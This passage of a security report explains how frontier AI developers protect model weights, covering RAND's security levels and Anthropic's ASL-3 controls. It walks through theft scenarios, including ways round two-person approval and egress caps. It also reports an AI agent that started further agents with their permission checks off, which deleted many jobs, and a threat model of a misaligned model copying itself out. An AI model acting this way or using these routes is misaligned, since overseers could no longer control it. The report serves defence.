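RAND assigned each safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route the safeguard blocks, then adjusted the assignments with the experts. Each level includes all the safeguards of the levels below it. RAND says an SL3 system can "likely" stop criminal groups and insiders, but for SL5 it says only that someone could plausibly claim the system stops most top-priority state operations.

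### Routes through staff and their computers

The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (above 80%). Each score applies to one operation against an average technology company with SL1 security. Success means getting closer to the weights, so a score of 5 doesn't mean the attacker will probably steal them.

| Route | Scores for OC1 to OC5 | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 3, 4, 5, 5, 5 | SL2: security keys, training and practice attacks. SL3: rules that software enforces, such as disabling links in outside emails |
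| Using exposed passwords or keys | 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 | SL1: multi-factor authentication. SL2: security keys, and a system that manages encryption keys |
| Extending access from one account to others | 2, 3, 5, 5, 5 | SL2: frequent removal of permissions people don't need. SL3: permissions that expire unless renewed |
| Attacking computers through a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 | SL3: two independent layers of security. SL4: stripped-down computers that run only approved programs |
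| Bribing or threatening staff | 1, 1, 4, 4, 5 | SL3: background checks and repeated screening. SL4: occasional integrity tests. SL5: personal protection, and no unsupervised access |
| Planting an employee | 1, 1, 1, 3, 5 | SL4: reliability checks like those for US nuclear weapons staff |

RAND puts employees who abuse their own access in OC3 rather than scoring them separately, because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a criminal group. At SL3, its main defence against them is to stop even authorised staff from reading the weights directly. It would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with the weights in an isolated room, and at most 20 make copies.

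RAND treats a route with a score of 1 as infeasible when assigning safeguards, but the route isn't safe to ignore. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20% chance of success, have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

The scores also depend on how RAND divides the attack routes. It gives criminal groups a 5 for social engineering but only a 2 for using a weaker login procedure, such as the one for people who have lost a security key. The callers who fooled Clorox's help desk used both routes at once. A company that looked only at the second score would underestimate the danger of its reset procedure.

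### A hijacked laptop at SL2

Suppose an attacker fully controls the laptop of a researcher who works with a one-terabyte model. The attacker can record the PIN, use any open session and wait for the researcher to touch a security key.

At SL2, the laptop holds no weights, because the company keeps them encrypted on servers. The researcher reaches those servers through the company's private network and has to use a security key, either for every sensitive action or again after a short period such as 60 seconds. But SL2 doesn't stop authorised staff from reading the weights, so an attacker who controls the laptop can wait for the researcher to touch the key and then start copying them.

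The server records the access in a log that nobody can edit, so the company may learn of the theft afterwards. RAND acknowledges that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, and an attacker with this much control of the laptop has an insider's access. Most of the SL2 safeguards that would help here, such as prompt software updates and email filtering, work by keeping the attacker off the laptop.

### SL3: the researcher can use the weights but not read them

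At SL3, the researcher no longer has permission to copy the weights, so the attacker doesn't either. RAND offers three ways for staff to work with them:

- They can use a narrow interface that the security team has checked, such as one that accepts text and returns the model's answer.
- They can run their own code beside the weights, on a server that limits how much data comes out.
- They can work freely in a room with no outside connections, which nobody may enter or leave with a storage device.

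The attacker can use the first two from the laptop. With the second, they can write a program that reads the weights, but the output limit stops them from getting much of the result. RAND suggests limiting total output to less than 1% of the weights' size a year, which is 10 gigabytes for this model. It also advises companies to assume that a useful copy is at most a tenth of the full size, because a thief can store the weights less precisely or use only part of the model. At 10 gigabytes a year, extracting even that 100-gigabyte copy would take ten years.

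The company has to enforce the limit across all accounts combined. RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month, for up to 50 accounts. This doesn't offer the same protection as RAND's other example, because one hijacked account would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, but all 50 together would need only two months.

The attacker might instead try to change the code that enforces the limit. SL3 requires at least two people to approve such a change, so the attacker would have to deceive or compromise a second employee.

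### SL4: hardware sets the limit

An OC4 attacker may know of many unpublished software flaws, so at SL4 RAND no longer relies on software alone to enforce the output limit. The weights are kept in a physically separate setup whose cables or other hardware restrict how fast data can leave. Requests pass through specialised hardware that can't run a researcher's code. From the laptop, the attacker can ask the model questions and perhaps request some training, but nothing they install there can make the connection faster.

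RAND suggests a limit of about 5% of the weights' size a year. This is looser than the SL3 example, but it covers every connection, including the one that serves customers. A 100-gigabyte copy would take at least two years. RAND says the right threshold needs more research.

Changes to the interface's code also have to wait for a set period, such as 24 hours, during which several people can see them and object. The delay matters if an attacker controls two employees' laptops and tries to propose and approve a change overnight. SL4 also calls for confidential computing, in which a protected part of the processor decrypts the weights and runs only approved code. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, although in 2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use on AI chips.

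RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker has an 80% chance of breaking any one layer, they get through two layers 64% of the time, four 41% of the time and eight 17% of the time. These illustrative figures hold only if the layers are independent. Bybit's three signers were not independent, because they all relied on one website.

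### SL5: the laptop has no route to the weights

At SL5, researchers who need direct access to the weights work in person, never alone, on a completely isolated network that the hijacked laptop can't connect to. Customers still need the model's answers, so RAND suggests running the public version inside a secure device similar to the hardware modules that protect signing keys. The device would process queries and allow limited training but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no existing device like this.

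Isolated networks can leak too. One expert told RAND that automated tests on classified networks found unintended communication about 300 times a year. RAND's recommendations allow up to 50 gigabytes a month to leave the isolated network, enough to move a 100-gigabyte copy of the weights in two months. The protection therefore depends on the several people who must review and approve each transfer.

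An attacker who can't steal the weights still gets whatever else is on the laptop, and may learn enough from it to help build a competing model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the techniques behind a model, lists 44 attack routes and proposes five further levels. RAND notes that a company can gather its weights in one place and secure them, but its techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some of these techniques.

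### What developers have promised

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that security varies across the industry and may not be enough against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights against criminal groups and insiders, the level of protection RAND calls SL3. Others have made no public security commitments.

This isn't enough to rank OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI on RAND's scale. A commitment describes what a company intends to do, and RAND's framework has no certificate to show that the company has done it. DigiCert, for example, had a standard for endpoint protection, but one of its support computers was missing that protection.

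RAND does ask for outside testing, which could provide better evidence. SL2 requires an accredited outside firm to test the system. At SL3, the developer has to give an elite testing team its designs, its code and an employee's credentials. That test resembles the hijacked laptop scenario, so a developer that claims SL3 could publish who ran it, when, and whether the team reached the weights.

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. RAND counts at least one leading model, and arguably two, that leaked irreversibly, citing reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Both can be true if a leak by someone with permitted access doesn't count as theft. The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence of good security, because many of RAND's national security experts said the vast majority of the top state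 attacks they knew of had never become public.

### Work towards SL5

In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." Several groups have since worked to make it possible. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people that wanted US AI developers to have the option of SL5 within three years. The task force now has more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and data centre operators, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

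The SL5 Task Force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March and updated it in June. The standard adapts a NIST catalogue of security controls to AI data centres. Its 43 controls mainly cover buildings, hardware and staff, because these take years to prepare. Its target is SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If that timetable is realistic, no developer is at SL5 yet.

The SL5 Task Force's *security architecture* places the weights in enclaves with a physical limit on outgoing data, which should hold even if other defences fail. Larger transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. This makes it hard to train one model across several sites, and the task force is asking for ideas. Its *open questions* also include whether suitable AI chips will be available in time.

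The standard covers the threat of a misaligned or compromised AI model, which RAND's 2024 study left out. The SL5 Task Force's *threat model* treats such a model as a kind of insider that might sabotage research or try to copy itself out. Background checks and bodyguards are useless against it, but a physical limit on outgoing data works whether a person or a program is sending the data.

Other researchers are working on the step from SL3 to SL4. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output for signs that someone is using it to smuggle out the weights. This is meant to make covert theft take days to years instead of minutes or hours. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for government involvement and proposes a national programme to reach SL5.

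### Expert judgement instead of measured attack rates

RAND's scores are rough averages of expert opinion. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and they disagreed most about the strongest attackers. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody knows how often a company at each level would lose its weights, so no measurements support asking for four layers of security instead of three.

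RAND replies that counting known attacks would be misleading, because the most capable attackers are the least likely to get caught. It also threw out scores that contradicted known cases. This supports the list of attack routes well, most of which real attackers have used, but supports the exact thresholds less well. Companies can measure some of what RAND had to estimate, for example by running software inside the protected setup that constantly tries to send data out, as SL4 calls for.

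The attacker classes may also go out of date, because RAND defines them by staff and budget. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly strengthen attackers with fewer resources. If AI tools let ten people do the work of a hundred, a criminal group could run an operation RAND would have expected only from a state, and SL3 would no longer be enough to stop such a group.

### Cost and slower research

The higher levels are expensive. At SL3, RAND asks for a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of all staff, whichever is greater, and at SL4 it asks for about 100 people. Researchers also lose popular software for finding errors and studying a model's inner workings, because it needs full access to the weights and so doesn't meet the SL3 rules. This slows their work, which may include research into making models safer.

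RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the weights couldn't be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND proposes restricting what people can do with the weights, so that more of them can keep working. A researcher who only needs the model's answers loses little by using a narrow interface.

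They disagreed just as sharply about output limits. The SL4 example allows the one-terabyte model to send out 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. A token, the fragment of a word that a model produces at each step, takes roughly four bytes, so the limit is about 400 tokens a second. If each conversation uses 40 tokens a second, the setup can serve only ten at a time. The company could run many protected copies, each with its own limit, but an attacker who reached several could take a different part of the weights from each. The objection to output limits is therefore strong for a popular public service and much weaker for an internal research system, which needs far less output.

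Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) accept that a usable standard has to take productivity into account. The SL5 Task Force aims to prepare the slow and costly parts early and leave the most disruptive restrictions until a model needs them. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to (SL5 Task Force, 2026). Delaying the restrictions spares researchers years of unnecessary disruption, but the developer has to recognise a dangerous model at least six months before a state tries to steal it.

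## Anthropic's controls on access to model weights

Anthropic uses its own scale, rather than RAND's, to set protections for its model weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of safeguards against theft of the weights and use of the model to make weapons capable of mass casualties. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how Anthropic first applied these safeguards, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 needed them, but couldn't rule out that it did.

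Theft matters partly because some of a model's safeguards are outside the weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post summarising the company's report of the same name, notes that Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fable 5 has broader coverage by classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

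### What still applies in late 2026

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, commits the company to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections but allows the specifics to change. Earlier versions listed the controls each level required. Anthropic dropped those lists because it found them too rigid, so it could now replace any single control if it believed the overall protection was as strong. It promises to report noteworthy changes, generally in the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

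Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists ten notable controls on weights:

- limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems
- approval by a second employee
- lists of approved software for staff computers
- hardware security keys
- logins only from approved company devices
- a block on writing weights to outside cloud storage
- hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts
- separation between parts of the network
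- central monitoring
- rejection of sensitive operations that come from unapproved network locations

According to the blog post, the August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which. Outsiders therefore know that a control exists but may not know its exceptions.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the latest changes. In April, the company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It believed that its defences were falling behind its growing use of AI agents and that Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers.

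### Two-person approval

An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, write a justification and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says these controls make the takeover of any one account less likely to expose the weights.

If a manager approved a list of researchers once a quarter, an attacker who took over any listed researcher's account would already have permission to access the weights. Requiring approval at the time of each request gives a second person the chance to question unusual ones, such as a colleague asking for the weights at two in the morning.

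Anyone who can change the approval system's code can bypass it, so Anthropic also has to protect that code. It requires extra reviews for some changes to its security infrastructure, names a team responsible for each critical part, and requires developers to sign their changes cryptographically. Signing is the weakest of these protections against an endpoint takeover, because malware on a developer's laptop may be able to use the signing key.

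Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but an attacker with access to the same model can test malicious code against it in advance. A human reviewer therefore has to decide on any change that affects who can access the weights.

### Approved-software lists

Security engineers call this control binary allowlisting. Before a program starts, the computer checks it against a list of approved programs and blocks it if it isn't there. Ordinary antivirus software blocks only programs it recognises as harmful, so it can miss new malware.

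An allowlist would probably have stopped several of the attacks already described, however convincing the caller or chat message was. The screensaver sent to DigiCert's analysts, the fake trading program at Safe and the false update that infected the Axios maintainer were all new programs that somebody had to run.

Anthropic claims only that the lists, together with its endpoint-protection software, block "less sophisticated malware". More capable attackers can use already-approved software, as the fake IT technicians did with Quick Assist. Malicious npm packages run inside the developer's normal programming tools. A list that allows everything from a known publisher would also allow malware signed with that publisher's stolen certificate.

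The control is awkward for an AI developer because its engineers create new programs every day. A company can let engineers run unapproved code on isolated servers and keep the strict list of approved programs on the laptops they use for email, approvals and logins.

### Narrow and temporary access

Temporary access to model weights limits when an attacker can use an employee's permission. If a researcher has permanent access but needs the weights for only four hours a month, malware on the researcher's laptop can use that access during all of the month's roughly 730 hours. Temporary access reduces this to four hours, or about 0.5% of the time. This helps most against brief intrusions, because malware that stays on the laptop all month can still use the access during those four hours.

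In October 2024, Anthropic planned to replace persistent, high-privilege access to the weights with temporary access that grants the fewest permissions necessary (reproduced in Anthropic, 2026). It also planned research tools that work without direct access to the weights, much like the narrow interfaces RAND recommends.

This work was still under way in 2026. The August post reports that the effort begun in April reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. It doesn't give a number, and "reducing" suggests that some accounts still have this access.

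Automated accounts are harder to protect than employees' accounts because the servers that answer customers' questions have to load the weights at all hours, and nobody can touch a security key each time one restarts. A company can limit such an account to one task on particular machines, and check that a machine is running approved code before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, which makes it harder for an intruder's program to pose as one of those servers.

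### Monitoring and decoys

Anthropic collects security logs in one place and uses automatic alerts to find unusual activity. Temporary access also helps reveal such activity. If only a few people open the weights each day, each with a written justification, an extra access is easier to notice than it would be among thousands.

Anthropic also uses honeypots, which are decoy systems set up to attract intruders. Its 2024 plans included fake model weights. No employee has a reason to open them, so even one attempt to do so is a strong sign of an intruder or a curious insider. The decoy works only if it looks real and few people know about it.

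A 2026 incident shows that monitoring can miss unauthorized use of models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models, including Mythos Preview, outside their assigned work. The access path stayed open for several weeks, until an outside tip alerted Anthropic, which closed it within 90 minutes. DigiCert also learned of its incident from an outside tip. The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, and nobody took any weights.

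The other incident involved an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* explains that an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion because its monitoring of AI use covered neither the employee nor the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this.

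Quiet copying might not have been noticed in the same way, although network monitoring could still have caught it. Anthropic says controls now in place would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks. By the end of August, it had extended its monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models.

### How long it takes to copy a terabyte

Egress limits are the control that Anthropic considers most specific to weights, because they use the size of the weights against the thief.

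An illustrative model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. A connection of 10 gigabits a second carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so it would transfer the whole model in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 1 megabyte a second, the transfer would take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days.

| Total outgoing rate | Full model, 1 TB | Half a byte per parameter, 500 GB | Reduced copy, 100 GB |
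|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Ten connections at 1 megabyte a second each | 28 hours | 14 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second in total | 11.6 days | 5.8 days | 28 hours |

The columns show the effect of compression. A thief can round each parameter to half a byte, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat but halves the amount of data to transfer. The last column uses RAND's assumption that a copy a tenth of the original size may still be useful. The thief has to create the smaller copy inside the protected network first, which takes computing power and gives the company another activity to detect.

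The middle row shows the effect of splitting the transfer across ten connections. The company can prevent that effect by applying one limit to all the connections combined. It also has to add up outgoing data over a long period, because a thief can stay below a daily alarm. For example, a thief who took 9 gigabytes a day would have a 100-gigabyte copy after twelve days without triggering an alarm set at 10 gigabytes a day.

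Whether 11.6 days is long enough depends on how soon someone notices the copying. DigiCert's attacker had access to an analyst's computer for ten days, long enough to copy 864 gigabytes at 1 megabyte a second. That is most of the full model and far more than the reduced copy. Safe's attackers spent 16 days in its cloud account before the theft and would have had time to copy the full model at that speed. A low speed limit is therefore useful only with an alarm that goes off within hours.

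### Why ordinary traffic makes a strict cap difficult

A commercial model constantly sends out data, so a cap on outbound data that is loose enough for its customers may also be loose enough for a thief. If 100,000 customers are receiving answers at once, each at 40 tokens a second and four bytes a token, the service sends 16 megabytes a second. With a cap that high, a thief who could use all of it could take a terabyte in about 17 hours.

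The company can avoid much of this problem by sending answers through a gateway that accepts only text from the model and holding all other traffic to a much lower shared cap. A thief would then have to disguise weights as answers. Checking that the answers match what the model would have produced, as researchers proposed in 2025, would slow this down.

Anthropic also has to move the weights to the places where Claude runs, which include Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, according to the February Risk Report. At 1 megabyte a second, sending a new one-terabyte model to a single site would take 11.6 days, so approved transfers must have a faster route. An attacker who can use or create such an exception doesn't have to defeat the cap. In 2025, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among its remaining tasks.

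Anthropic doesn't publish its cap. In May 2025 it called the control preliminary and experimental, and expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. When it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic promised further work on them. The February 2026 report claims only that the limits make a large theft slower and easier to detect.

According to the August post, Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default, which stops data from going to unapproved servers. This complements a cap that slows data going to approved servers.

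### One request from a hijacked laptop

Suppose a company uses the controls Anthropic describes, and an attacker takes over the laptop of a researcher who is allowed to request temporary access to the weights. The attacker got in through approved software, so the allowlist didn't block the attack. For illustration, assume that access lasts four hours at a time and that total outgoing data is capped at 1 megabyte a second.

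1. *Login.* The system requires a security key. The attacker waits until the researcher is logging in to something else and gets an extra touch. The device and network checks pass, because the request comes from the researcher's own laptop.
2. *Justification.* The attacker reads the researcher's messages and copies the wording of an earlier request. This step creates a record but doesn't stop anyone who can write a plausible sentence.
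3. *Second approver.* A colleague sees a request they didn't expect. If they phone the researcher, the attack stops here and the company learns that the laptop is infected. A reply in the company's chat system isn't enough, because the attacker can answer from the laptop.
4. *Temporary permission.* If the colleague approves, the attacker has four hours. The system should tell the researcher by phone that the permission has started.
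5. *Use inside the protected network.* The attacker can now read the weights with whatever tools the permission covers. Cloud storage rules stop them from writing a copy outside the company's control.
6. *Attempted export.* The attacker tries to send the weights out through an approved connection. In four hours the cap allows 14.4 gigabytes, about 1.4% of the model. They would need seven such periods for a 100-gigabyte copy and 70 for the full terabyte.

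An attacker can skip steps 2 and 3 by waiting for the researcher to make a genuine request. The colleague phones to check, the researcher confirms, and the attacker uses the permission alongside the researcher. Two-person approval can't detect this, because both people are doing their jobs properly. The company has to rely on limiting what the permission allows and how much data can leave.

The calculation in step 6 also assumes that copying stops when the permission expires. An attacker who first copies the weights to a less protected folder inside the network can keep exporting them from there for days. Storage rules therefore have to apply inside the company as well as at its boundary. Anthropic's older ASL-2 standard already called for strict control of copies on company networks and for storing weights only on approved, restricted systems.

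### When the second approver fails

If the attacker also controls the approver's computer, they can approve their own request, though they may first have to trick the approver, too, into touching a security key. Anthropic says the requester must use a physical key but doesn't specify how the approver confirms.

An attacker is more likely to control the approver's computer if the requester can choose the approver. Suppose an attacker has an independent 10% chance of having infected each employee's computer. If the system assigns one approver at random, the attacker has a 10% chance of controlling that person's computer. If the requester can choose from 20 approvers, the attacker needs to control only one of their computers, and the chance of controlling at least one is 88%. The system should therefore pick the approver, preferably from another team.

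An attacker gets the same result with less effort if an approver agrees without reading the request. Approvers are more likely to do this if they see 30 requests a day and every request in the past year has been genuine. Tools that let researchers work without direct access help by making requests rare. An approval screen on a separate device reliably shows the approver who will receive what.

After either failure, the attack moves to step 6, where its success depends on the cap. The attacker can also renew the permission as often as they like, so the limit of 14.4 gigabytes per period becomes 86.4 gigabytes a day. A separate alarm for repeated requests by the same two people could stop this by the second or third period.

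### The attackers Anthropic leaves out

The ASL-3 security standard aims to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal groups, activists, terrorists, corporate spies, and state programmes that attack many targets with known techniques. It excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten other groups with state-level resources and the ability to exploit software flaws unknown to the developer.

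These exclusions depend on who the attacker is as well as how difficult the attack is. The North Korean hackers who robbed Bybit began by getting one developer at Safe to run a fake trading program. If the same hackers targeted Anthropic, they would appear to be out of scope, even if they used a trick no more advanced than that. Anthropic's controls might still stop them, but the standard doesn't guarantee it.

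Anthropic originally left states out because a model at this level wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. That reasoning is harder to apply to later models, since Anthropic expected Mythos to attract well-resourced attackers. For models that could replace scarce experts in creating new biological weapons, Anthropic's policy recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to RAND's SL4, while Anthropic itself commits to protection at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because competitors with weaker protections might then set the pace of AI development.

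The August 2026 report still puts sophisticated insiders and advanced state attacks out of scope, according to the blog post, and adds that no leading AI developer can yet defend against them. It also predicts that stealing the weights will become relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it harder to misuse the model through normal access or to imitate it from its answers.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company began two ambitious research projects by April. According to the policy, such projects are meant to find ways to resist the world's best-resourced attackers. Anthropic redacted the public roadmap, partly to avoid helping those attackers.

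### The dispute over insiders

On 14 May 2025, in the same month that it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider as anyone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. A basic insider is anyone without such access. The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition doesn't depend on skill. The standard therefore covers a dishonest sales employee but not a dishonest researcher who works with the weights.

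Critics objected that the excluded group could include hundreds of people, some of them at partner companies with different interests from Anthropic's, and that few readers would realise this from the policy. The group's size depends on what counts as access. An engineer who can move encrypted weights to a new server can't necessarily read them, and may not be able to do anything with them without the action being logged.

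In the policy's record of revisions, Anthropic explains the change by saying that the danger ASL-3 addresses comes from many people using a model without safeguards. It considers this more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that reliably gets past the safeguards, than from theft. It also says that relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they add little to the risk. A separate threshold, for models that can do AI research, mainly concerns sabotage by the AI itself, which doesn't require theft.

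The comparison with jailbreaks is reasonable as a claim about likelihood, but one insider who published the weights could give large numbers of people a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't fix that with an update as it can a jailbreak. The small number of employees is a better reason to control them closely than to leave them out, since strict rules would burden few people.

The exclusion also matters for outside attackers, because hijacking a researcher's laptop gives them much of an insider's access. The standard covers criminal groups, so the controls have to stop a group that has gained this access, even though the standard doesn't promise to stop an employee from misusing it. An outside attacker is easier to catch in some ways. The real researcher may notice something, and a phone call from the approver to the researcher would expose the attacker but not a dishonest employee.

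RAND's SL3 is broader on this point because it covers insiders with access to sensitive systems, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent despite the shared number. Anthropic's policy does recommend much stricter rules for the industry once AI can automate research. These would restrict even the most privileged insiders, including a company's chief executive.

### Keeping a model private

*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), an article from the news site Axios, reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic said it had no current plans to release a model that its August report calls Model 2.

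Not releasing a model prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't protect the weights, which are already on the developer's servers. An unreleased model is also a more valuable target, because a thief would be the only outsider who has it. It is easier to protect in one respect, though. Because it doesn't have to serve millions of customers, the developer can give it a much lower egress cap and fewer approved connections until it decides to release the model.

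### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic has several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required outside audits. The certifications show that the company runs an organised security programme, but they don't measure whether a capable attacker could copy the weights. Outside auditors also reviewed an early design of the ASL-3 controls and made what Anthropic calls important suggestions. The 2025 report doesn't name the auditors or publish their findings. It says the company hires outside teams to simulate attacks, but doesn't give the results.

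The most specific outside test was of a related system, Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents. A staff member of METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking that system in early 2026. According to the blog post, the tester found several new vulnerabilities and Anthropic has fixed some of them. A similar test of the weight controls would be just as likely to find vulnerabilities.

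Anthropic's policy includes two kinds of outside review. About once a year, a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good. Outside experts must review a Risk Report and its redactions, but only if the report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can request a review at other times. At least 200 employees, who are not independent of the company, see the full Risk Report and can object if the public version is misleading.

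Redacting the caveats is defensible because an attacker would benefit from knowing which control has an exception. Anthropic could still publish the outcome of a test like the one RAND asks for at SL3 without revealing those details. If the outside team tried to export a dummy file the size of a real model, Anthropic could report how many gigabytes got out before someone stopped the transfer.
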